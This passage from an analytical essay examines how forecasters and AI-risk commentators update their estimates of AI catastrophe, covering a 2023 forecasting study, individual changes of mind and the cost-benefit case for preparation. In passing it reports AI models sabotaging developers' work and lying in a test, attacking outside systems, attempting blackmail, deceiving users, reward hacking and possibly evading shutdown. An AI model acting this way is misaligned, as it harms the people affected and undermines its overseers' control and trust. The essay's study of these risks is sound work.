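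Another reader accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, he wrote, it is probably not strong enough to be an exception. That is a serious point, but superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

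### Disagreement about when

The two groups gave much closer answers to a broader question. A participant proposed asking about the next thousand years and including disasters short of existential catastrophe, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable on average. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that at least one of these outcomes will happen in a given period.

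| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, highlights the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years. Skeptics and concerned participants also both gave about a 90% chance to AI surpassing people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

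The skeptics' 7.6% is the most important number in the table for early preparation. It is about 60 times their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and it covers disasters that almost anyone would want to prevent. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The skeptics' low estimate for existential catastrophe therefore reflects their belief that humanity is hard to wipe out more than a belief that AI will be safe.

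### How reliable are the figures?

The participants never said how much the absence of an event would move them. They gave their present estimate, the chance of the event, and their estimate if it happened, and the researchers calculated the rest:

estimate if it does not happen = (present estimate − chance × estimate if it happens) / (1 − chance)

For Yael this is (22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685, or 19.4%. The formula follows from conservation of expected evidence, so it gives the estimate a consistent person should reach. Yael might not actually react that way to seven quiet years. The result also depends on a guess about how likely the finding is. If Yael had guessed 10% instead of 31.5%, the same quiet years would have lowered the estimate only to 22.1%.

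The group medians are harder to interpret, because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. Participants answered the question about self-copying AI twice, once after thinking for about ten minutes and once after about an hour. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median was 20% if evaluators found the abilities and 12% if they did not. A person who started at 25% could not consistently give both answers, because at least one of them would have to be 25% or higher.

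After an hour's thought, the concerned group's estimate was 25%, falling to 22.78% if the record stayed clean until 2030. The quick version had suggested that a clean record would halve the estimate. The longer version deserves more weight, but 22.78% is far more precise than the study can support.

Answers changed even more on a question about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate after such disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one, so the disasters would have raised the group's concern in the quick version and lowered it in the longer one. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people may have been thinking about what the disasters would reveal about AI, and others about how governments would respond.

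People may also misjudge what would change their minds. The concerned participants generally did not expect new policies to move them much, but during the project one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown seem more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this inconsistency, which suggests that at least some worried people are easier to reassure than they think.

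With only 11 people in each group, chance also affected the rankings. The researchers resampled their data many times to see which results held up. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group, but the order of many other questions was mostly noise. The figures can support the claim that an agreed solution to alignment would matter far more to concerned people than another quiet year, but not fine comparisons between green flags ranked close together.

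### Which questions have already been answered?

Almost all the questions had a deadline of around 2030, but at least one appears to have been settled early. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or any open problem on the mathematician David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof found with AI arrived in November 2026. Formally, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to decide whether AI supplied the key pieces.

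The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. It was among the most impressive achievements on the list, but it provided almost no evidence about the risk. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not, a difference too small to mean much when the medians come from different people.

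Other questions have been partly answered. One was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which the study defined to include hacking on its own initiative. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on outside systems seem to meet that part of the definition. It is less clear whether a developer has responded to such behavior by trying to disable or destroy a system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer can keep a model off the market without disabling it.

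The most important crux, whether AI can copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down, is still unresolved. In October 2026 METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, which suggests it has not concluded that AI can do this. The wording could lead to disagreement before 2030 about what counts as evading shutdown. Evaluators might count a model that restarts copies of itself on rented computers, or they might insist that it be able to break into a secured data center, which is much harder.

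AI has progressed faster than either side of the original tournament expected. The superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is some evidence that the skeptics misjudged timing, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk, because most of them did not base their low estimates on AI being bad at mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

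### What prominent people have said in public

Few public figures have been as specific as the study's participants about how far evidence would move them. One exception is Christiano, who wrote down before the Olympiad bet how much a gold medal would change two of his estimates.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has bet on what AI will be able to do. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three out of five tasks by 2029. One task was to reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which is nearly identical to a question in the 2023 study. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000.

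These are clear tests, and they commit Marcus in advance. But the odds in the second bet are so generous to him that he should accept it even if he thinks AI has a 90% chance of succeeding. The bets also test only what AI can do. Marcus has argued that unreliable AI in wide use can do great harm even if it is far below human level, so he could win both bets and still want strict regulation. He has given no comparable test for that claim about harm.

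*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement by Anthropic, describes what the company would do in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, but gives no numbers. In the optimistic scenarios, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control AI more capable than people. Anthropic wrote that it would then try to prove this to the world, so that governments could stop anyone from building such systems.

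In the statement, Anthropic said that research should reveal which scenario is real, but not which results would settle the matter. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it would assume that the situation might be pessimistic until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. This precaution is sensible, and it leaves room for reassuring evidence. But because Anthropic didn't define "sufficient", outsiders can't tell whether several years of well-behaved models should count, and they can't hold the company to an answer.

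Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view of AI as a normal technology would be contradicted if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They have not said how likely that is or to what extent lesser events would change their view, partly on principle. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no similar past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

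That objection also applies to the figures in the 2023 study, though more strongly to the estimates than to the comparisons between them. A participant who can't say whether the risk is 5% or 40% may still know that a solution to alignment would be much more reassuring than a pause in investment. Narayanan and Kapoor could rank events this way without giving any probabilities.

Barnett and colleagues imply, by comparison with a coworker's cookies, that specific evidence of a hidden plot would make them take the danger more seriously. They don't say how much evidence they would need or what it would look like in a model. In a staged scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged its developers' work and lied about it. Some people might accept that kind of behavior as evidence, while others would want to see it happen outside a test.

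Yudkowsky and Soares have been clearest about what would not reassure them. Their arguments about dragons and about models trained to sound friendly give them little reason to change their minds because of slow growth or the most common evidence of successful alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident that they would be hard to move in any case. The strongest green flag in the 2023 study had a likelihood ratio of 0.06. If someone 99% sure that alignment will fail gave an agreed solution to alignment the same weight, their estimate would fall only to about 86%. Lowering it to 50% would take evidence that is 99 times as likely if alignment succeeds as if it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares do not name a result that strong in their arguments about slow growth and friendly behavior.

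## Have people changed their minds as the evidence came in?

Some people have changed their minds a great deal, in both directions. In 2026 a leading safety researcher cut his estimate of the risk to about a seventh of what it had been, and a well-known economist raised his tenfold. Changes this large are unusual, and several of the most prominent people on each side have hardly changed their views.

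### A safety researcher who became less worried

David Dalrymple ran a £59 million program at ARIA, a British government research funder, to get useful work out of AI systems that nobody could trust. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

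Dalrymple told Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* that about 14 years earlier he had not been worried, because he expected very intelligent machines to become wise as well. DeepMind's Go programs changed his mind. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and still beat the version that had learned from human games. Dalrymple took this to mean that a machine could gain dangerous strategic skill without picking up any human values.

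He then changed his mind back because of language models. He had questioned each new model to see whether it was becoming wise, and until 2025 he thought none was. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first to impress him. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says that what he saw in recent models seemed "vastly more likely" under his early optimism than under his later pessimism.

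The midpoint of Dalrymple's estimate fell from 45% to 6.5%, mainly because he talked to models. That drop divides the odds by about 12. Of the good news considered in the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned people, only a solution to alignment that experts accept would have moved the median concerned participant further, though only slightly.

Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple's opponent in the dialogue, doubts that such conversations are good evidence. He finds that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, and he thinks people who spend many hours with a model absorb its associations and tastes without noticing. Dalrymple concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, and in late 2024 he was discouraging people from exploring models this way.

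The main difficulty is that a model trained on what people have written about ethics might give wise answers because it has understood what is good, or because it imitates whatever thoughtful people approve of. Claude Fable 5 admits in its introduction to the later interview that both theories predict the model's agreement with Dalrymple equally well. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the agreement is almost no evidence for one theory over the other.

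Dalrymple does sometimes reach negative conclusions with his method. He called OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and thought Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction. But other people can't easily check his judgments, and he says his evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it.

By the time of that interview his estimate was below 5%. He had left the ARIA program, which continues under Nora Ammann, and was working on how to train models toward wisdom. But he called even a 5–8% risk "unacceptable", and he still lists engineered pandemics and a military first strike among the dangers.

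### A researcher who quit

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, Transformer reports. His essay from the month before, *Alignment will happen by default*, names some of the results behind his optimism. In one, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut the model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. They never updated the detector during training, so the model had ample opportunity to learn to fool it. He had also expected reinforcement learning to cause far more reward hacking than it did.

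Garriga-Alonso warned in the essay that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. He gave up that incentive when he quit, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. All the evidence he cited is older than Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project. He did not give up on preparing for AI, since his list of more important problems includes bioterrorism and the danger that somebody will use AI to become a permanent dictator.

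Less prominent writers on AI forums have also lowered their estimates. One went from about 5% to 1%, based on what he called a general impression. Another became less worried because of the properties of language models, but still thinks alignment research is only 10% to 20% complete and will probably not be finished in time.

### Skeptics who became more worried

The economist Noah Smith moved the other way in early 2026. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1% and the chance of civilizational collapse at perhaps 1%. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he now puts the chance of either at about 10% (Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, so his change is about as large as Dalrymple's.

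Smith, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, explains what he had missed. In 2023 he argued that language models could not destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. He had not foreseen that they would write and run code by themselves, although code is also a language and is easier to check than most. He now fears that someone will use AI agents to design and release a deadly virus. (He blames the gloomy tone of another post on a bad mood, because his rabbit was sick, but says his fear of catastrophe had grown for other reasons.)

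Smith's figure of 10% has less support than his reasons for worrying. He asked several AI models for an estimate, and their first answers were about 1.5%. He says he "badgered" them with further considerations until their estimates reached 10%, where they stopped rising. He then noticed that forecasters in a 2023 study clustered around 0% and 10%, and decided that people should at least act as if the 10% group were right. It is also unclear how much his own estimate changed. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier about the same dangers, Smith first answered "probably about ten percent", then explained that he had not been thinking about such agents at the time.

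Smith and Dalrymple could both be right, since they changed their minds about different dangers. Smith still thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to choose to kill people. He worries about obedient AI in the hands of a murderous person, so he finds it reassuring when agents stray from their instructions, because an unreliable agent is a less effective weapon and people can learn from a small disaster before a large one happens. As an example, he says the authorities began to closely watch fertilizer that can be made into explosives only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

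If Smith lowers his estimate when models disobey, conservation of expected evidence requires him to raise it when they obey. The fall in misbehavior that reassured Jan Leike in 2025 should have made Smith slightly more worried, unless the models also became better at refusing dangerous requests. Smith says he would lower his estimate if there were proof that agents are very hard to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

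Other skeptics have revised only part of their view. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin writes that she "seriously underrated the AI industry" and had not expected AI-trained industrial robots to work. But she still sees no real goal-seeking in current models, and thinks a system would need it before it could reliably protect itself or gather resources. The journalist Dylan Matthews criticized the concern about AI risk in 2015. According to Velikov, in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews now takes the wild predictions of people with that concern seriously, though he remains skeptical of some.

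*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a change of feeling more than a revised estimate. Its writer found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about it, and deep down still doubted that people could lose control of AI within a few years. An incident with a swarm of AI agents, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, finally made the danger feel real. Feelings may matter more than estimates in determining whether someone acts.

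### People who have not moved

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, values the recent progress but does not think it has reached the main problem. Like Leike, he thinks the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which has not happened yet. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he expects many of them to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

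*Foom & Doom 2* gives a different reason for not changing one's mind. It expects dangerous AI to be a different type from today's language models, and calls it bizarre that researchers who focus on those models put the chance of doom at 50% or less. Anyone who holds this view can consistently dismiss the good behavior of language models as evidence about future AI, but then has to dismiss most of their bad behavior too, such as a blackmail attempt by Claude.

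Yudkowsky still fears that there will not be enough time to learn from mistakes. Barnett has complained for years that Yudkowsky and his colleagues fit each result to their theory afterward. Yudkowsky replies that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will make.

Yudkowsky's chess example, like his comparison with a Ponzi scheme, depends on long experience, since people have seen chess programs win thousands of games. Most theories about an endpoint also predict something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month. Yudkowsky made one prediction of this kind in his Olympiad bet with Paul Christiano. It did better than Christiano's, but it tested Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would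 progress, not his view of alignment.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to Yudkowsky's circle too. If its members have become more confident in their views since ChatGPT appeared, they should have become less confident had the models behaved differently. They can reasonably give cheating and blackmail more weight than friendliness, because the misbehavior survived training meant to make models friendly, but they should still count friendliness as some evidence against their views.

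The same complaint applies to people who predict that AI will hit a wall. Without a date or a test, no new record can disprove that prediction, because the wall could always be further on, and people kept making it after the false alarms of 2024 and 2025. Gary Marcus has at least tied his skepticism to bets with deadlines. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks many influential Americans have changed their minds since those false alarms. In remarks that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #162*, he adds that belief in a wall is still common in academia and among the governments of middle-sized powers, and that it would return in Washington after one more apparent stall.

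### How the old forecasts scored

People can misremember what they used to believe, so written forecasts are a better record. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

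| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were also less worried about extinction, underestimated it by more. All four surprises had much the same cause, language models improving faster than people expected, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by less than 4 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for all four would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

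Across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The scores therefore don't show who is right about extinction. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

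AI experts don't always predict AI progress better than generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and AI experts underestimated it even more.

People who expected very fast progress have sometimes overestimated it, but have still done well overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how its staff ranked among 413 people who made forecasts about AI in 2025. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, 41st. Each did worst on a test where he had predicted more progress than happened.

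### The same people, asked twice

If different people answer a survey the second time, its results can shift without anyone changing their mind. Even when people do come to expect advanced AI sooner, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters have long tended to place such AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, and suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly could help separate real updating from noise.

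The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked members how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the 2022 tournament, moved more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

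Forecasters may not have changed their minds enough. The survey's median forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The question was about AI's importance, and people can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to do more harm. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

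### An evening at Harvard

People also change their minds when they hear an argument, even if nothing new has happened in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

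Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

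| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from typical. It had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median answer started at 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so some people may have raised their answers to please him. Nobody asked them again weeks later, and the drop among experts comes from only two people.

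Still, the pattern fits the 2023 study, in which the skeptics barely changed their minds after weeks of argument. People who know little about AI risk may change their minds after an hour because the arguments are new to them, but those who know the arguments well need new evidence, and they disagree about what counts as evidence.

### How much weight a change of mind deserves

At least one prominent person was likely to change their mind whether alignment is easy or hard, although each reversal attracts attention because it is rare. Suppose 200 well-known people follow the subject closely, and each has a 3% chance of becoming much less worried in a given year if alignment is easy and a 2% chance if it is hard. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 99.8% if alignment is easy and 98.2% if it is hard, so hearing about one such person is almost no evidence that alignment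 is easy.

Counting everyone who changed their forecast, in either direction, would be more informative. In the institute's panel, 15% of participants raised their forecast of AI's importance by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. If those shares hold for the 264 experts and superforecasters, a journalist could have found almost 30 people who had become much less impressed by AI, even though the average forecast rose that year.

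Readers also tend to discount converts from the other side, as most skeptics in the 2023 study said they would. Even people who share Dalrymple's background have not simply adopted his views. Ivan Vendrov, who thinks Dalrymple understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, called his recent writings "quite strange and under-discussed".

People's reasons for changing their minds are more useful than the fact that they did, because others can check some of those reasons. Anyone can test whether coding agents make it easier to misuse AI, as Smith fears, or repeat the lie-detector experiment that impressed Garriga-Alonso. Dalrymple's private sense that a model has become wise is much harder to check, although it led to the largest drop in any one person's estimate.

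## If the danger looks smaller or further off, how much preparation is still worthwhile?

Preparation that takes few resources is still worthwhile even if the estimated danger falls a lot, but preparation that takes many may not be. If the danger is further off, slow projects such as training people and building institutions become more valuable, while research tailored to today's AI models becomes less valuable.

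### When a measure pays for itself

A measure is worth taking if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units and has a 1% probability, a measure that removes 1% of the risk prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 units. If the measure costs 100 units, it is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If it costs 5 units, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%.

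| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 100? | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.12% | 12 | No | Yes |

Someone whose estimate of the danger falls from 20% to 5% should still take both measures. The same is true after a larger drop like David Dalrymple's, from about 45% to 6.5%. The median skeptic in the 2023 forecasters' study, whose final estimate was 0.12%, should take only the cheaper one.

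A fall from 20% to 5% does matter for more expensive measures. A measure that costs 1,000 is worthwhile at 20% but not at 5%. A long halt to AI development may be one of these measures, since it would delay medical and economic benefits. Collecting incident reports costs very little by comparison.

Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who thought there "should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both are far too high. That is right for any measure already worth its cost at 1%, but wrong for measures that cost between 100 and 2,500 in the example, which are worth it at 25% but not at 1%.

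### How much economists would spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does the same kind of calculation with real quantities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

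Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even though Jones counts only the lives of people alive today. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

Spending drops to zero because even the first dollar buys only a limited reduction in risk. By Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

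Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (1/2), *T* is the number of years available (10), and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The product of the three is 3. Since *W* is proportional to the risk, the product falls below 1 once the risk is less than about a third of 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would therefore spend nothing, even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years.

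This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which the cheap measure was worthwhile at 0.12%. The results differ because Jones uses one curve for the effect of all spending, without separating good measures from bad ones. Any real list of measures would include a few very cost-effective ones, and a skeptic could fund only those.

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the right amount at 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year and far above present spending. This estimate is weakest on how much the spending would reduce the risk, since a field with a limited number of trained researchers could not spend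 $310 billion usefully next year.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. But that figure assumes the risk would certainly be avoided, which nobody can guarantee, so it doesn't show that spending 10% on the measures now available would be sensible.

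Companies have less reason to pay for preparation than society does. Suppose a company would bear a thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. At a probability of 5%, the cheap measure prevents an expected loss of 500 units for the world but only 0.5 for the company, so the company won't pay 5 units for it. Jones also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to keep racing if it slows down. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

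### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The decision rule is easy to abuse because a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, it could be a trillion units instead of a million, and the measure that costs 100 would be worth taking at any probability above one in a hundred million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI is above or below that. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any other loss.

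People who think the risk is very high also have less reason to assume such an enormous loss. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it would survive only about four more full centuries on average. Preventing one catastrophe would then not secure a vast future unless it also made later centuries safer.

Jones avoids this problem by leaving out future generations, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like his too. A 1% chance of billions of deaths is already enough to justify drastic policies, and they think nobody has a sound basis for the 1% estimate.

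They add that a forecaster's good record on other questions would not help. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a rare danger ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Since the expensive measure in the example is worthwhile only if the danger's probability is above 1%, track records cannot settle whether to take it.

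This is a strong objection to treating such estimates as measurements, but governments still have to decide what to do. Doing nothing is right only if the probability is below the threshold, so choosing it also requires a judgment about the probability. That judgment is easier when the threshold is very low.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Such policies are worthwhile even when the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. Suppose the measure that costs 100 units is a better defense against cyberattacks, and it saves 98 units by stopping ordinary criminals. Its net cost is 2 units, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe is above 0.02%.

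Measures can also backfire. If one has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, it removes only 0.2% on average. Both thresholds in the example then rise fivefold, to 5% for the expensive measure and 0.25% for the cheap one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that they can't be confident of that if the risk is as uncertain as they say, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

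### Work that should come early and work that goes stale

The value of preparation also depends on when people do it. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives "nearsightedness" as a reason for waiting, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

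Changes in AI have already made earlier questions less relevant. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, because the dominant systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models then picked up a good understanding of those values from human text.

Other work is more valuable when it comes early. The sooner people have a better strategy, a training program or a well-run organization, the longer they benefit from it. Building a field can also multiply effort, and Ord thought one early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Such investments are less likely to become obsolete, because trained people, money and political influence can move to whatever problem turns out to matter most.

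Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, so adding people late cannot speed it up by much. Ord was least sure about this reason, since examples from business suggested that a lead of about two years was enough. But the new encryption standards took almost eight years, so some of this work takes much longer.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, added that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it comes early, only people working now can prepare for it, but if it comes late, many more people will have time to work on it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he compared the case where AI of roughly human ability arrives within 20 years with the case where it arrives in the 50 years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going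 from 10 to 20 years of work then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth a hundred times as much to the smaller effort.

He compared the value of an extra year of work on each problem by multiplying three ratios:

value for early AI / value for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total work, late to early

His colleagues' median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would eventually get 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

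This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, where it does, work on late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably in between. Each ratio was based on answers from only five to eight people, which varied enough to reverse the conclusion.

He also warned that preparing for an early danger will usually look foolish afterward. If dangerous AI has a 1% chance of arriving by some date, 99 times out of 100 it will not have arrived and the work will seem wasted. A decade without dangerous AI is therefore weak evidence that preparing was a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not show that a family should have skipped insurance.

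### Preparing after a plateau

A plateau would make transformative AI more likely to arrive late, so slow projects would have a better chance of finishing in time. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord uses his own plans for a book as an example. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. His median date is 2038, so a project that pays off then keeps half its value. If a plateau lowered the chance of arrival by 2038 to 25%, the project would keep 75%.

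Work aimed at early AI would lose value if progress stalled. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the ratio of its value to that of work on late AI would fall from 3.3 to 1.65 if a plateau halved the odds of early arrival relative to late arrival. If the ratio halved again, work on late AI would become slightly more valuable.

Research that depends on the details of today's models would lose even more. It would have more time to become outdated, and if language models had stopped improving, the next dangerous system would be more likely to use a different method. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay. Policies can become outdated too. Ord thinks export controls on chips could backfire by 2035, because they give China a reason to build up its own chip industry and many years to do it.

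A delay also affects how much to spend each year. Jones kept the risk at 1% and changed the number of years before it arrives.

| Years until the danger | Best spending per year | Total, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.85 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 |

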